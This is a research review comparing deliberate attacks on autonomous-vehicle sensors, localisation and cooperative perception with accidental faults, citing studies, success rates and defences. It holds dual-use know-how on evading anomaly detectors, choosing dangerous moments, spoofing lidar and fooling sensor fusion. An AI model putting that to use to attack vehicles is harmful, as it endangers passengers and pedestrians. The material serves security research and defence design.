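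These results come from attacks on 2020 software using recorded data. They also assume that the attacker follows the car and tracks its position precisely. Multipath could in principle cause a slow drift too, but it would have to keep shifting the position estimate in one direction while the filter's uncertainty was high.

### Checking the position against lane lines

Cameras in many driver-assistance systems already measure how far the car is from the centre of its lane. In 2023, Shen, Luo and colleagues, in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, used this measurement in a defence called LD3. It compares the distance seen by the camera with the distance calculated from the position estimate and the map. If $r_i$ is the difference at step $i$, LD3 computes

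$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + |r_i| - b),$$

where $b$ is an allowance for ordinary disagreement, and raises an alarm when $S_i$ passes a threshold. With an allowance of 0.6 metres, a steady difference of 0.8 metres adds 0.2 to the total at every step. A moderate error that lasts will therefore trigger the alarm, although a larger one that lasts for a single step may not.

In tests on 562 attack traces from city streets and highways, LD3 detected every FusionRipper attack and raised no false alarms in normal driving. On average, it detected the attack before the car was half a metre off course. A defence designed for small robotic vehicles, which compares sensor readings with a model of the vehicle's motion, did little better than guessing. The researchers simulated the effect of each attack on the camera by adding the expected sideways movement to lane measurements from normal driving.

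When the car only braked hard after detecting the attack, it still went as far off course as the attacker wanted in more than 75 per cent of cases on one highway, because it steered by the false position as it slowed. LD3 instead blends the camera and position estimates while the car stops, giving less weight to whichever has the larger accumulated deviation. With LD3, the car touched a lane line in only 4 of the 562 cases and always stopped inside its lane.

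Shen, Luo and colleagues also tested LD3 on a full-sized research vehicle in a car park, at up to 4 metres per second. They inserted the drift into Autoware's position output instead of transmitting false satellite signals. With LD3, the vehicle stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane centre, whereas without it a tester had to press the emergency button to keep the vehicle from hitting the kerb.

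A faulty receiver that produced the same drift would trigger LD3 too. LD3 needs visible lane lines, so worn or snow-covered lines could disable it without any attack. An attacker who deceived both the camera and the position estimate could in theory avoid the alarm.

### What vehicles send to one another

A position error can spread to other vehicles, because cars that share data have to place it on a common map. *Fusion or Confusion?* gives the example of one car appearing twice. In *From Threat to Trust*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025) discuss an earlier attack that used GPS spoofing to misalign shared data, and note that the attack reduced detection performance only slightly more than random position errors did.

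The simplest messages between vehicles give the sender's own status, such as its position and speed. In cooperative perception, vehicles also share what their sensors detect. They can send a list of detected objects, raw lidar points, or features, which are the numbers a neural network computes from a scan before it locates objects. Raw data contain the most information, but one lidar frame can take 4 megabytes, so sending ten frames a second would require 320 megabits per second. An object list is small but leaves out detail that could help another vehicle recognise a partly hidden object. Most recent research systems share features as a compromise.

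A receiving vehicle combines these data with its own. This helps most with objects it can't see, such as a pedestrian behind a parked lorry, but reports of those objects are also the hardest for it to check.

### Why a signature doesn't make a message true

Vehicle communication standards protect messages with digital signatures. The sender calculates a signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact message, so an outsider can't pose as a known vehicle or alter a message without being detected.

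A valid signature does not show that a message's content is true. Someone who controls a participating vehicle can change its data before the vehicle signs them, and the message will pass every check. A vehicle with a miscalibrated lidar also sends incorrect data with valid signatures. Withdrawing a sender's credentials can keep it out later, but only after someone discovers that its data are wrong.

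Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, showed that such an insider can add false objects to another vehicle's perception output or remove real ones. Their attacks succeeded in more than 86 per cent of simulated attempts. The attacker has to finish the false data before it knows what the victim's next scan will contain, so it works from the previous one. In tests with three real vehicles running Apollo, the attacks ran fast enough to cause hard braking and collisions.

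Their defence has each vehicle share a map that marks every area as free, occupied or unknown. A conflict arises if one vehicle marks an area as free and another marks it as occupied, or if the final object list puts a car in free space. The defence detected 91.5 per cent of attacks with a false alarm rate of 3 per cent. It also reveals accidental perception faults, provided that at least one properly working vehicle can see the area.

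Wang, Muller and colleagues are more critical, pointing to results in the same paper where the defence caught only about 40 per cent of removal attacks, with up to 60 per cent false alarms. An attacker can falsify its free-space map as well as its sensor data, and ordinary map errors can look like attacks. The overall detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the defence protects a hidden pedestrian.

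### Removing an object from shared features

Many systems that combine features use an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the vehicles whose data seem most informative at each point. The attack designed by Wang, Muller and colleagues, SOMBRA, alters the attacker's features so that they both attract weight and hide an object. With $N$ vehicles, the attacker's share of the weight can be at most

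$$\alpha_a \le \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+N-1},$$

where $\Delta$ is the increase the attacker achieves in its relevance score. With five vehicles and no increase, the limit is 20 per cent. An increase of 3 raises it to 83 per cent. Even with 50 vehicles, the same increase would allow a share of up to 29 per cent instead of 2.

Their defence, LUCIA, compares the features from all the vehicles and gives less weight to any that differ strongly from the rest. The table shows how often SOMBRA removed a chosen object without a defence, and how often the vehicle still detected the object with LUCIA.

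| Fusion model | Object in view: removed without defence | Object in view: detected with LUCIA | Object out of view: removed without defence | Object out of view: detected with LUCIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 99.6% | 94.0% | 98.8% | 52.8% |
| CoAlign | 99.1% | 94.9% | 98.4% | 60.0% |
| Where2comm | 78.2% | 94.7% | 77.8% | 71.9% |
| V2VAM | 97.4% | 85.9% | 97.2% | 37.7% |

The defence works much better for objects the vehicle can see itself. For hidden objects, which are the main reason to share data, it failed in 28 to 62 per cent of cases. These tests used simulated traffic, usually with two to five cooperating vehicles, and an attacker who knew the fusion model. When the attacker also knew the defence and adapted to it, the vehicle still detected the object in 56 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

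Shared perception can also lose objects without an attacker. In a simulated traffic jam with 50 cooperating vehicles, AttFusion missed 40 per cent of the objects before any attack, because each vehicle's contribution received so little weight. The SOMBRA attack raised this to 99 per cent.

### Small shifts that add up

A defence that looks for large disagreements can miss small ones, much as the outlier test misses a slow drift in position. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) exploited this by shifting a real car's position in the shared data by at most half a metre per frame. The tracking software gradually follows the false path, and the prediction software may then predict that the car will change lanes.

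In closed-loop simulation, making a car appear to move into the victim's lane caused unnecessary braking in 75 per cent of scenarios. Making an approaching car appear to move away increased the risk of a collision in 40 per cent. Existing defences detected fewer than 13 per cent of these attacks. One reason is that the shifted box still overlaps the real car, so the vehicles' maps conflict little. Another is that the attack changes only about 50 of the roughly 140,000 locations in a feature map, so a measure of overall similarity barely changes.

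The defence proposed in the same paper examines the area around each object that matters to the planner. It detected 58 to 84 per cent of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. If that rate applies to individual frames, a system running at ten frames a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, so each alarm would need a further check before the vehicle acted on it.

*Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) proposes a defence that goes beyond a single comparison by considering consistency over time and each sender's past behaviour. According to *GLST* (2026), several malicious vehicles can form a false consensus, which defeats trust scores based on the distance between vehicles' data. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) covers attacks on the trust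 scores themselves. An honest vehicle with a bad sensor could also receive a low score, especially if it is the only one to see an object from a particular side.

Shared data can also expose attacks on a single vehicle's sensors. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses scans from neighbouring vehicles to find false lidar points, since current spoofing equipment can usually reach only one lidar at a time. The method adapts a procedure for diagnosing faults, and it identified the attacks correctly in simulation. However, it assumes that any mismatch comes from one of three known attacks, so it would presumably label an accidental reflection as an attack.

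### Lost, late and honestly mistaken messages

Radio messages often fail without anyone interfering. If a message is lost, the vehicle relies on its own sensors and any other messages that arrive. It has less information, but that information is still true, as Wang, Muller and colleagues point out about jamming. Losing messages is therefore usually less dangerous than receiving false ones, although the vehicle may miss an object that only another car could see.

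A late message describes where objects used to be. A car travelling at 54 km/h moves 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second. If the message carries an accurate time stamp, the receiver can correct for the delay by shifting the car's reported position forward along its path. At the same speed, a clock error of 33 milliseconds makes the corrected position wrong by half a metre, which is as far as the attack by Zhang, Zhang and Mao shifts it in one frame.

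Deliberate and accidental errors may still differ in pattern. A clock error shifts the reported position of each moving object in proportion to its speed but does not affect parked cars. An error in the sender's own position shifts every object the sender reports. An attacker can change the reported position of a single car without affecting the others, but a detector can cause the same error by misjudging where a partly hidden car is.

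Messages can also cause delay by overloading the receiver. In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) designed shared data that made a vehicle's processing more than 90 times slower, and each frame took over 3 seconds on their test vehicle. A car at 54 km/h covers 45 metres in 3 seconds. The attack succeeded in every trial. An ordinary burst of traffic or a software fault could also overload the processor, depending on the traffic and the hardware.

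### Data altered between the sensor and the computer

An attacker who has compromised a sensor's software or its connection to the vehicle's computer can change a correct measurement after the sensor has taken it. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, studied attackers who can read and alter one sensor's data but have no access to the rest of the vehicle. Such attackers don't know what the other sensors detect or how the driving software works.

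The altered data must still look like normal sensor output. A receiver can reject a lidar scan if its point count or packet timing falls outside the expected range. The attacks stayed within these limits by changing distances inside otherwise normal packets or by replaying earlier data with new time stamps. In simulation, a false object made Apollo brake hard, and replayed lidar data made it hit a stopped car.

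One tracking program that combines lidar and camera data depended far more on the lidar. Random errors of about half a metre in the lidar's detections made tracking much worse, while large random errors in the camera's bounding boxes had little effect. Because the errors were random, the result applies to a faulty lidar as well as a compromised one.

Simple checks catch many accidental faults. A loose connector usually causes missing packets or gaps in their timing. A checksum, a short number calculated from the packet's contents, reveals most packets corrupted by electrical noise. However, an attacker who alters the data may be able to calculate a new checksum to match. A code based on a secret key exposes the change, unless the attacker alters the data before the sensor applies the code. Signatures on messages between vehicles have the same weakness.

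A frozen frame is harder to classify as a fault or an attack. If a camera keeps sending the same image with its original time stamp, the receiver can detect that the image is old. But if a software fault gives each copy a new time stamp, the data pass the timing check, just as they do in a replay attack. The receiver could still detect the frozen image because it repeats exactly, while real images contain changing noise, but a replay of several seconds of genuine data includes that noise.

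Stopping the data entirely can be enough to disable a vehicle. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, interfered with lidar data inside a real autonomous vehicle's sensor, causing an emergency stop they describe as "indistinguishable from a benign fault".

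## Why can a chosen error do more harm than a random one, even with several sensors?

An accidental fault occurs at an arbitrary moment, when usually nothing is close enough to the vehicle for the error to matter. An attacker can wait until the vehicle needs to brake, and may also be able to choose the sensor and the target.

### Average loss and worst loss

Let $d$ be a disturbance, such as the loss of one car from the object list for half a second at a particular moment, and let $L(d)$ be the harm that follows. If accidents cause disturbance $d$ with probability $p(d)$, the expected loss is

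$$\mathbb{E}[L(d)] = \sum_d p(d)\,L(d).$$

An attacker who can cause any disturbance in a set $A$ can pick the most harmful one, so the loss is

$$\max_{d \in A} L(d).$$

A rare but dangerous disturbance adds little to the average harm, but it can determine the worst case. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely disturbances, and only one causes a crash. An accidental disturbance then has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a crash, while an attacker who can produce the dangerous one causes a crash every time. Someone who tests 300 disturbances at random has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no crash, so a clean record in random testing is weak evidence that the vehicle can withstand an attack.

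### A search for dangerous faults

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) compared random faults with chosen ones in simulation, using two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. They were studying accidental computer faults, not attacks. They counted the vehicle as unsafe if it came within a metre of an obstacle ahead or crossed the edge of its lane.

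About 5,000 randomly injected faults over several weeks produced no unsafe situation. In 2,400 of them, the researchers flipped one or two bits in the graphics processor that ran DriveAV. Only 1.9 per cent of these faults changed a driving command, and the vehicle recovered every time. The software soon recalculated its commands from fresh sensor data, its filters smoothed out brief jumps, and most driving situations left room for a small error. Another 7.35 per cent made the software crash or hang, but the researchers did not count these cases as unsafe because they expected a backup system to take over.

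They then wrote a program to search for the most dangerous combinations of fault and moment. It used the safety margin

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}},$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is how far the vehicle can travel before it hits something and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is how far it needs to stop. The program went through a recorded drive without faults, scene by scene. For each possible fault, a statistical model predicted the vehicle's speed and direction a moment later. The program kept the faults that would reduce a positive margin to zero or less.

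In one example, the vehicle is travelling at 33.5 metres per second when another car cuts in and reduces the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault that raises the throttle setting from 0.2 to 0.6 then causes a crash. A few seconds earlier, the same fault would probably have used up only part of the margin.

The search covered three city scenarios driven by Apollo. Each had 2,400 scenes and 41 kinds of fault, or 98,400 possible faults. Simulating all the faults for one scenario, at nine minutes each, would take 615 days. The search took less than four hours and selected 561 faults. Simulating those took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them (82 per cent) made the vehicle unsafe. Jha and colleagues describe the search as 3,690 times faster than exhaustive testing, but that figure compares the four hours with the time needed to simulate only one scenario's faults. Counting all three scenarios and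 the 54 hours of simulation, the search was about 760 times faster.

The 460 faults came from only 68 of the 7,200 scenes. Dangerous moments included when the software first registered a pedestrian, when the vehicle began to brake, and when it took a bend with no car ahead to follow. The search found nothing dangerous in the scenario where the vehicle had its lane to itself.

Only about 1 in 640 of the faults on the three lists is a confirmed hazard, so a fault drawn at random from those lists would seldom be dangerous, unless the search overlooked many hazards. However, the random and guided tests were not a controlled comparison, because much of the random testing flipped processor bits in DriveAV, while the guided search changed the outputs of Apollo's software modules. This difference may explain part of why the random tests produced no hazards in 5,000 injections and the guided tests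 produced 460 in 561.

Jha and colleagues built the search to find dangerous accidents, but it works as a well-informed attacker would, by finding a moment when the safety margin is small and an error that removes it. It has more access to the vehicle's systems than an attacker at the roadside would. The throttle command accounted for 24 per cent of the selected faults, and an input to the controller that smooths the driving commands for 18 per cent. Another 15 per cent changed the class of an object after sensor fusion, for instance by making the object disappear, which a sensor attack might also achieve. An accident could cause any of these faults at the same dangerous moment. The search identifies such accidents but does not estimate how often they happen.

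### Ten missed frames in a row

Trackers bridge short gaps in detection, so an error usually has to last to be dangerous. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of them, independently each time. The probability that it misses the pedestrian in all ten frames of a given second is $0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$. If an attacker's interference succeeds on 90 per cent of frames, also independently, the probability is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35.

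This comparison makes accidents look far too harmless, because accidental misses are not independent. A pedestrian who is carrying a large sheet of cardboard looks just as odd in the next frame. Suppose instead that 1 pedestrian in 100 looks unusual, and that the detector misses unusual pedestrians in 90 per cent of frames and all others in 0.1 per cent. The overall miss rate is still about 1 per cent, but the probability of ten misses in a row is now

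$$0.01 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.0035.$$

Once an unusual pedestrian appears, the detector does as badly as it does under attack. The attacker's advantage is that they can create that situation instead of waiting for it. In this example the advantage is a factor of 100, whereas it was more than $10^{19}$ when we assumed independence.

Real errors can outlast their cause. In tests by Jha and colleagues, a single processor fault sometimes led the software to misclassify an object for up to eight frames in a row. The effect of a persistent error still depends on its timing. In one run, the vehicle made up for 30 consecutive false throttle commands by braking afterwards. In another, the same number came too late for the vehicle to stop.

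### When two sensors fail together

A second sensor helps only if it works when the first one fails. Suppose, again for illustration, that a camera and a lidar each miss 1 per cent of objects. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object with probability $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as low sun. If $p$ is the miss rate and $\beta$ is the share of misses with a common cause, the joint rate is

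$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011.$$

That is about eleven times the rate for independent sensors, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Adding a third sensor that the sun also affects would barely help, since the first term would stay at 0.001. An attacker who finds one disturbance that defeats every sensor makes the common cause much more frequent than it would be by accident.

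Designers also have to decide what the vehicle does when its sensors disagree. If it accepts any object that either sensor reports, it misses a real object only when both sensors miss it, but it also accepts a phantom from either one. If it requires both sensors to confirm an object, it accepts few phantoms, but a failure in one sensor is enough to hide a pedestrian. The table shows illustrative results for sensors that each miss 1 per cent of real objects and report a phantom 1 per cent of the time, with independent errors.

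| Rule for accepting an object | Real objects missed | Phantoms accepted | Sensors an attacker must fool to hide an object | Sensors an attacker must fool to create a phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports it | 0.01% | 1.99% | 2 | 1 |
| Both of two sensors report it | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1 | 2 |
| At least two of three sensors report it | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |

With two sensors, the rule that best protects against hidden pedestrians also makes phantoms easiest to create, and an attacker who knows the rule can choose whichever is easier, hiding a pedestrian or creating a phantom. The table overstates how often accidental phantoms pass a rule that requires agreement, because both sensors would have to produce a phantom in the same place. An attacker can aim both false signals at the same place.

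Many systems use more complex methods than these rules. Some use a neural network that learns during training how to combine data from all the sensors. DriveAV had another safeguard, a separate network that detects open road instead of objects. Jha and colleagues credit it with helping to keep the vehicle safe when they removed an obstacle from the object list. Apollo had no such network and was more vulnerable to the same fault.

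### What accidents do to a vehicle with camera and lidar

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated 16 kinds of camera fault and 8 kinds of lidar fault in Apollo, which combines data from the two sensors. For each kind of fault, they generated 100 traffic scenarios and ran each one with and without the fault. They counted a safety violation only if the vehicle drove safely in the same scenario without the fault. Violations included collisions, obstructing other road users, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination.

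The table gives the average number of violations per 100 scenarios for some of the faults.

| Accidental fault | In the camera | In the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor points in the wrong direction | 0.6 | 95 |
| Sensor has moved from its position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Rain, snow or mud on the sensor | 10.2 (rain), 22.6 (snow) | 85.8 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Damage or ageing | 34.2 (broken lens) | 60.8 (weakened laser beams) |

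A misaligned lidar could nearly always matter, but a misaligned camera rarely did. Misaligning both sensors raised the count only to 95.9. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo relies on the lidar to locate objects and uses the camera mainly to help classify them. The calculation for two interchangeable sensors therefore does not fit Apollo, where the camera can't fully replace the lidar.

In the same results, the 24 kinds of fault caused a mean of about 35 violations per 100 scenarios, while tilting the lidar caused 95. Someone who could choose the fault could therefore do much more harm than an average fault would.

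Some faults were dangerous only in particular places. When a colour error gave the camera image a reddish tint, Apollo misread a green traffic light as red and stopped. With a yellowish tint, it misread a yellow light as green and drove on.

Tian and colleagues also combined faults with the same cause, such as glare that overexposes the camera and blinds the lidar. They explain that a camera and a lidar often lose different parts of the scene, so each can fill in what the other has missed. Strong light can remove the same part from both, and it markedly increased the number of violations.

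In each scenario, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and adjusts its most successful attempts, searched for the fault settings that disturbed Apollo's driving most, so the counts are not accident rates. When the researchers chose settings at random instead, they found significantly fewer violations. The figure of 95 means roughly that the search could find a harmful tilt in 95 of 100 scenarios, not that 95 per cent of tilted lidars would cause a violation.

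The team then repeated some of the dangerous cases with a real vehicle running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, the failure recurred in 60 per cent of cases with a partly covered camera lens, 82 per cent with a tilted lidar and 92 per cent with strong light on both sensors. All these cases had already failed in simulation, so the percentages measure how well the simulation predicted real failures. The team produced the strong light by shining a bright lamp at the vehicle, which an attacker could also do.

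### Attacks on vehicles with several sensors

Early attacks on perception fooled only the camera or only the lidar, and researchers often recommended fusion as a defence because the other sensor would still be right. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged this assumption with an object that neither sensor's software could detect. A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly affects a lidar. A change of shape affects both sensors, because it moves the lidar's points and alters the shading in the camera image.

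Cao and colleagues started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone. They moved the points on its surface by up to 2 centimetres along each axis until both detectors stopped recognising it. This required full knowledge of the detectors and a simulation of both sensors that showed how each small change affected the result.

Apollo's detectors found the ordinary cone in all 100 recorded street scenes, but both missed the deliberately altered cone in every scene. When the researchers instead moved the surface points randomly by about the same average distance, both detectors missed the cone in only 8 per cent of scenes. Some of the random changes were as large as 10 centimetres, so greater deformation does not explain why the deliberately altered cone was missed more often. The random shapes were not a sample of real wear, but they show how a single battered object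 could make both sensors fail by accident.

Both detectors missed the object, so no fixed rule for combining their results could have recovered it, though a radar might still have detected it. The physical evidence is more limited than the simulations. With a lidar on a real vehicle, the detector found an ordinary box in 84 of 99 frames and an altered one of the same size in 1 of 108. The researchers tested camera and lidar together only on a miniature road, where the altered cone went undetected at 18 of 20 positions and the ordinary one at 1 of 20. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the ordinary one.

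Another attack works without fooling the camera. Because a single camera judges distance poorly, false lidar points anywhere along the line of sight to a car still seem to match the camera image. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that a few dozen false points in line with a real object deceived three lidar-only designs and five models that combine camera and lidar. The attacker did not need to know how the perception software worked. Choi reports in *Cyber-Attacks Can Fool LiDAR on Autonomous Vehicles* that the attack can shift a car's apparent position by several yards, which could make cruise control react as if the car ahead were braking or speeding up.

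A stereo camera could help expose this attack. But Spencer Hallyburton, who led the study, said that nobody had sufficiently validated software for deciding whether a lidar and a stereo camera agree, or what a vehicle should do if they don't. The same problem would arise if a lidar were accidentally misaligned.

More recently, researchers have tried to make two sensors detect the same nonexistent object. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) added a picture of a car or pedestrian to a recorded camera image and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. They used 400 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and placed each phantom 20 to 40 metres ahead. A detection system built around PointPillars, a network designed for lidar point clouds, reported 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5 per cent), including 88 per cent of the false cars and 83 per cent of the false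 pedestrians.

Khan and Hasan edited the data digitally and did not build the projector and lidar spoofer that a physical attack would need. They also took the false objects from recordings of real ones, so the result resembles an ordinary detection test in which the system correctly recognised convincing data. The paper reports no trials with only the false image or only the false points, so it doesn't show how much the agreement between the sensors contributed.

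Research on fusion attacks is sparse. Khan and colleagues found only 7 studies of them among the 48 perception studies in their 2026 survey, and some of those 7 interfered with just one sensor. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues published one of the few coordinated attacks, which used objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar at the same time. Only 15 of the 48 studies in the survey included real-world tests. Khan and colleagues also criticise papers that demonstrate an attack on one sensor and then recommend fusion as a defence without testing it.

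### Attackers have limits too

One objection to worst-case results is that a real attacker cannot cause every disturbance a researcher can simulate. The maximum depends on the set $A$, and a simulation that ignores physical limits makes that set too large. Attackers also choose an action, not its exact effect. A more realistic measure is

$$\max_{a \in A} \mathbb{E}[L(d) \mid a],$$

where $A$ now contains the actions open to the attacker and the average covers everything that could go wrong with action $a$, including poor aim.

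Khan and colleagues list several physical obstacles to creating a phantom that deceives both camera and lidar. A projected pattern fades with distance and in sunlight, and many cameras have a filter that blocks most infrared light. A stronger beam may overload the camera instead of producing an image of a pedestrian. The false image and the false lidar points also have to reach the vehicle at nearly the same time. At 54 km/h, a delay of 50 milliseconds puts them 75 centimetres apart.

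Attacks succeed less often under tighter limits. When Cao and colleagues limited each surface point of the cone to moving half a centimetre along each axis, the success rate fell from 100 to 76 per cent. A toy car designed to fool one pair of detectors fooled other pairs about 75 per cent of the time. These rates are still high, but they come from simulations that place the object exactly where the attacker wants it.

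An attack that must last for many frames is especially sensitive to such losses. In the example of the hidden pedestrian, interference that succeeds on 90 per cent of frames has a 35 per cent chance of lasting for ten frames in a row. If it succeeds on only half of them, the chance drops to 0.1 per cent, below the 0.35 per cent for accidental misses. Real attacks may do better because their failures tend to cluster, and an attacker who has found the right aim may keep it for several seconds.

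The risk also depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attacker targets one pedestrian encounter in a million and hides the pedestrian for a full second in 35 per cent of attempts. Unusual pedestrians in the same example would cause 10,000 times as many misses of that length as the attacks would. None of these studies estimates the real frequency of attacks. Choi thinks someone is unlikely to set up lasers to trick individual cars on a highway, but much more likely to do so in a military setting, where a single vehicle can be a valuable target.

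However, a low attack rate may not stay low. Publishing a weakness in a detector might lead to more attacks, but it does not increase the share of pedestrians who look unusual. If manufacturers protect the lidar, attackers can turn to the camera.

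## Do these attacks work on moving commercial vehicles, and have they happened?

Most of the attacks described so far fooled one part of a vehicle, usually a detector. This may not change how the vehicle drives, because another sensor or the tracker may compensate for the error. Even if a parked car disappears from the object list, the vehicle may already be following a path that passes well clear of it.

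### Following an error to the brakes

Zhang, Luo and colleagues mapped these obstacles for the attacks in their survey of 121 papers. Their map, the System Error Propagation Graph, links each attack to the errors it causes inside the vehicle and then to a physical result such as a collision. Some links hold only if a condition is met, such as the lidar outweighing the camera in sensor fusion, and otherwise the error spreads no further.

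The graph also rates each error for precision, which is how well the attacker controls it, and continuity, which is how consistently it lasts from frame to frame. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of frames cannot get the top rating for continuity, although a tracker can raise the rating again by bridging the gaps. Other entries record how far from the vehicle the error appears and whether it changes over time.

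The graph's intensity rating compares the error an attack causes with ordinary faults. The top level is for deviations larger than faults typically cause, while the lowest covers errors that are "not observable or indistinguishable from benign faults". The researchers assigned these ratings by judgement, not by testing whether anyone could tell the attacks from faults.

In the survey's worked example, an attacker spoofs a lidar to make a vehicle brake hard for a nonexistent car. The direct approach is to place the false car right in front of the vehicle, since the planner brakes hard only for close objects. But a real car at that distance returns a dense cloud of points, which is difficult to imitate. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider it hard to spoof an object within 5 metres of a modern lidar with a robust detector.

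The attacker can instead make a false car appear farther away and exploit the vehicle's predictions of where it will go. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 54 km/h, and a false car appears 45 metres ahead and 3 metres to one side, drifting towards the vehicle's lane at 1 metre per second. In three seconds the vehicle will have covered the 45 metres and the false car the 3 metres, so the software predicts a collision. The planner may then brake at once, even if the false car never comes close.

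The attack works only if the false car persists for many frames and moves plausibly, and the vehicle gives the lidar more weight than the camera. Zhang, Luo and colleagues think existing spoofing methods can meet the first two conditions. Sato and colleagues could not make newer lidars show a chosen shape, so the attack would be harder on vehicles that use them.

The graphs are qualitative. Two experts independently drew each one by hand and then settled their differences. Fifteen specialists in vehicle security later reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53 per cent were satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty. A graph can show that a path to a crash exists and what might block it, but not how likely the crash is.

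### Why success against a detector may not carry over

Few researchers have tested whether their attacks get past the other sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined 59 attacks on object detection or localisation and found that researchers had evaluated only 4 with sensor fusion running.

In both camera images and lidar scans, objects are also harder to hide or fake when they are close to the vehicle, where errors have the most immediate effect. Sustaining an error is difficult too. In one earlier study of trajectory prediction, keeping a prediction wrong for six frames was much harder than making it wrong in one.

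Weather, lighting and a lack of knowledge about the target vehicle further reduce an attacker's precision. One published attack distorts a lidar's point cloud with false satellite signals, but its design relies on the victim's own lidar data, which a remote attacker is unlikely to have.

Simplified test software can exaggerate what an attack achieves. Researchers often choose and connect their own detector, tracker and prediction network, whereas Apollo switches between several prediction methods. Earlier attacks exploited a neural network that Apollo uses only when the other vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. In another published attack, objects placed around a parked car caused the prediction software to predict that the car would move, and the approaching vehicle braked. Apollo makes no predictions for stationary objects, so this attack would fail there.

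Some errors matter only in particular scenes. A missed stop sign leads to a collision only if someone is crossing, while a phantom obstacle directly ahead is dangerous almost anywhere.

The later stages can also make a small error worse. Zhang, Luo and colleagues showed this by altering recorded nuScenes data in software. In one scene, they made a nearby car's label alternate between "car" and "motorcycle". The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and, after half a second, discarded the original car and its history. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the car no longer had a predicted path. In another test, delaying the lidar by one second made a fusion model miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In a third, an error of less than a metre in the autonomous vehicle's estimate of its own position made another car appear to be about to accelerate towards it.

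All three disturbances could occur without an attacker. A detector may not clearly distinguish a car from a motorcycle, and ordinary delays and positioning errors could cause the other two. The jaywalking test by Piazzoni and colleagues involved a similar loss of tracking history. The three demonstrations are selected examples, so they show that small errors can grow but not how often this happens.

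### Hiding signs from cars on the market

Commercial systems are harder to study because manufacturers keep the software secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial sign-recognition system. The altered signs consistently fooled the car in real driving conditions, but the result may not apply to other systems.

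In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 or 2024 models from best-selling US car brands. They drove each car at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park towards a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Printed stickers on the sign were meant to hide it from the car's camera.

The researchers rebuilt three published attacks and designed each pattern against two publicly available networks, because they had no access to the cars' own software. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both. The researchers tested each of the 30 resulting combinations of attack, network, car and sign three times.

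Without stickers, the cars displayed the correct sign every time. With stickers, they still did so in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations. For the other two, the car failed to show the stop sign in any of the three runs. The overall success rate of the attacks was 6.7 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent against networks that the attacker had not used to design the pattern.

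Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both signs. The overall rate does not show that an attacker with the right pattern might fool that function reliably but never fool the other cars. Three runs is also a small sample. An attack that works only 37 per cent of the time would succeed in all three runs about one time in twenty.

### How a car's memory changes the success rate

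While investigating the low overall rate, Wang and colleagues showed each of the four cars a sign for one to three seconds while the car was stationary, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the cars kept the sign's location in memory until they passed it. A tracker usually keeps an object in memory for no more than about three seconds.

This memory makes hiding a sign harder, since the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Creating a false sign becomes easier because a single success is enough. Suppose the car has $m$ chances to detect and memorise a sign on its approach, and let $f_j$ be the attack's success rate at chance $j$. The study estimates the overall success rates as

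$$S_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad S_{\text{false}} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

If an attack has five chances and a 50 per cent success rate at each, it will hide a sign about 3 per cent of the time, because it must succeed at all five, and create a false one about 97 per cent of the time, because it needs to succeed only once. The usual measure, an average over frames, would give 50 per cent for both.

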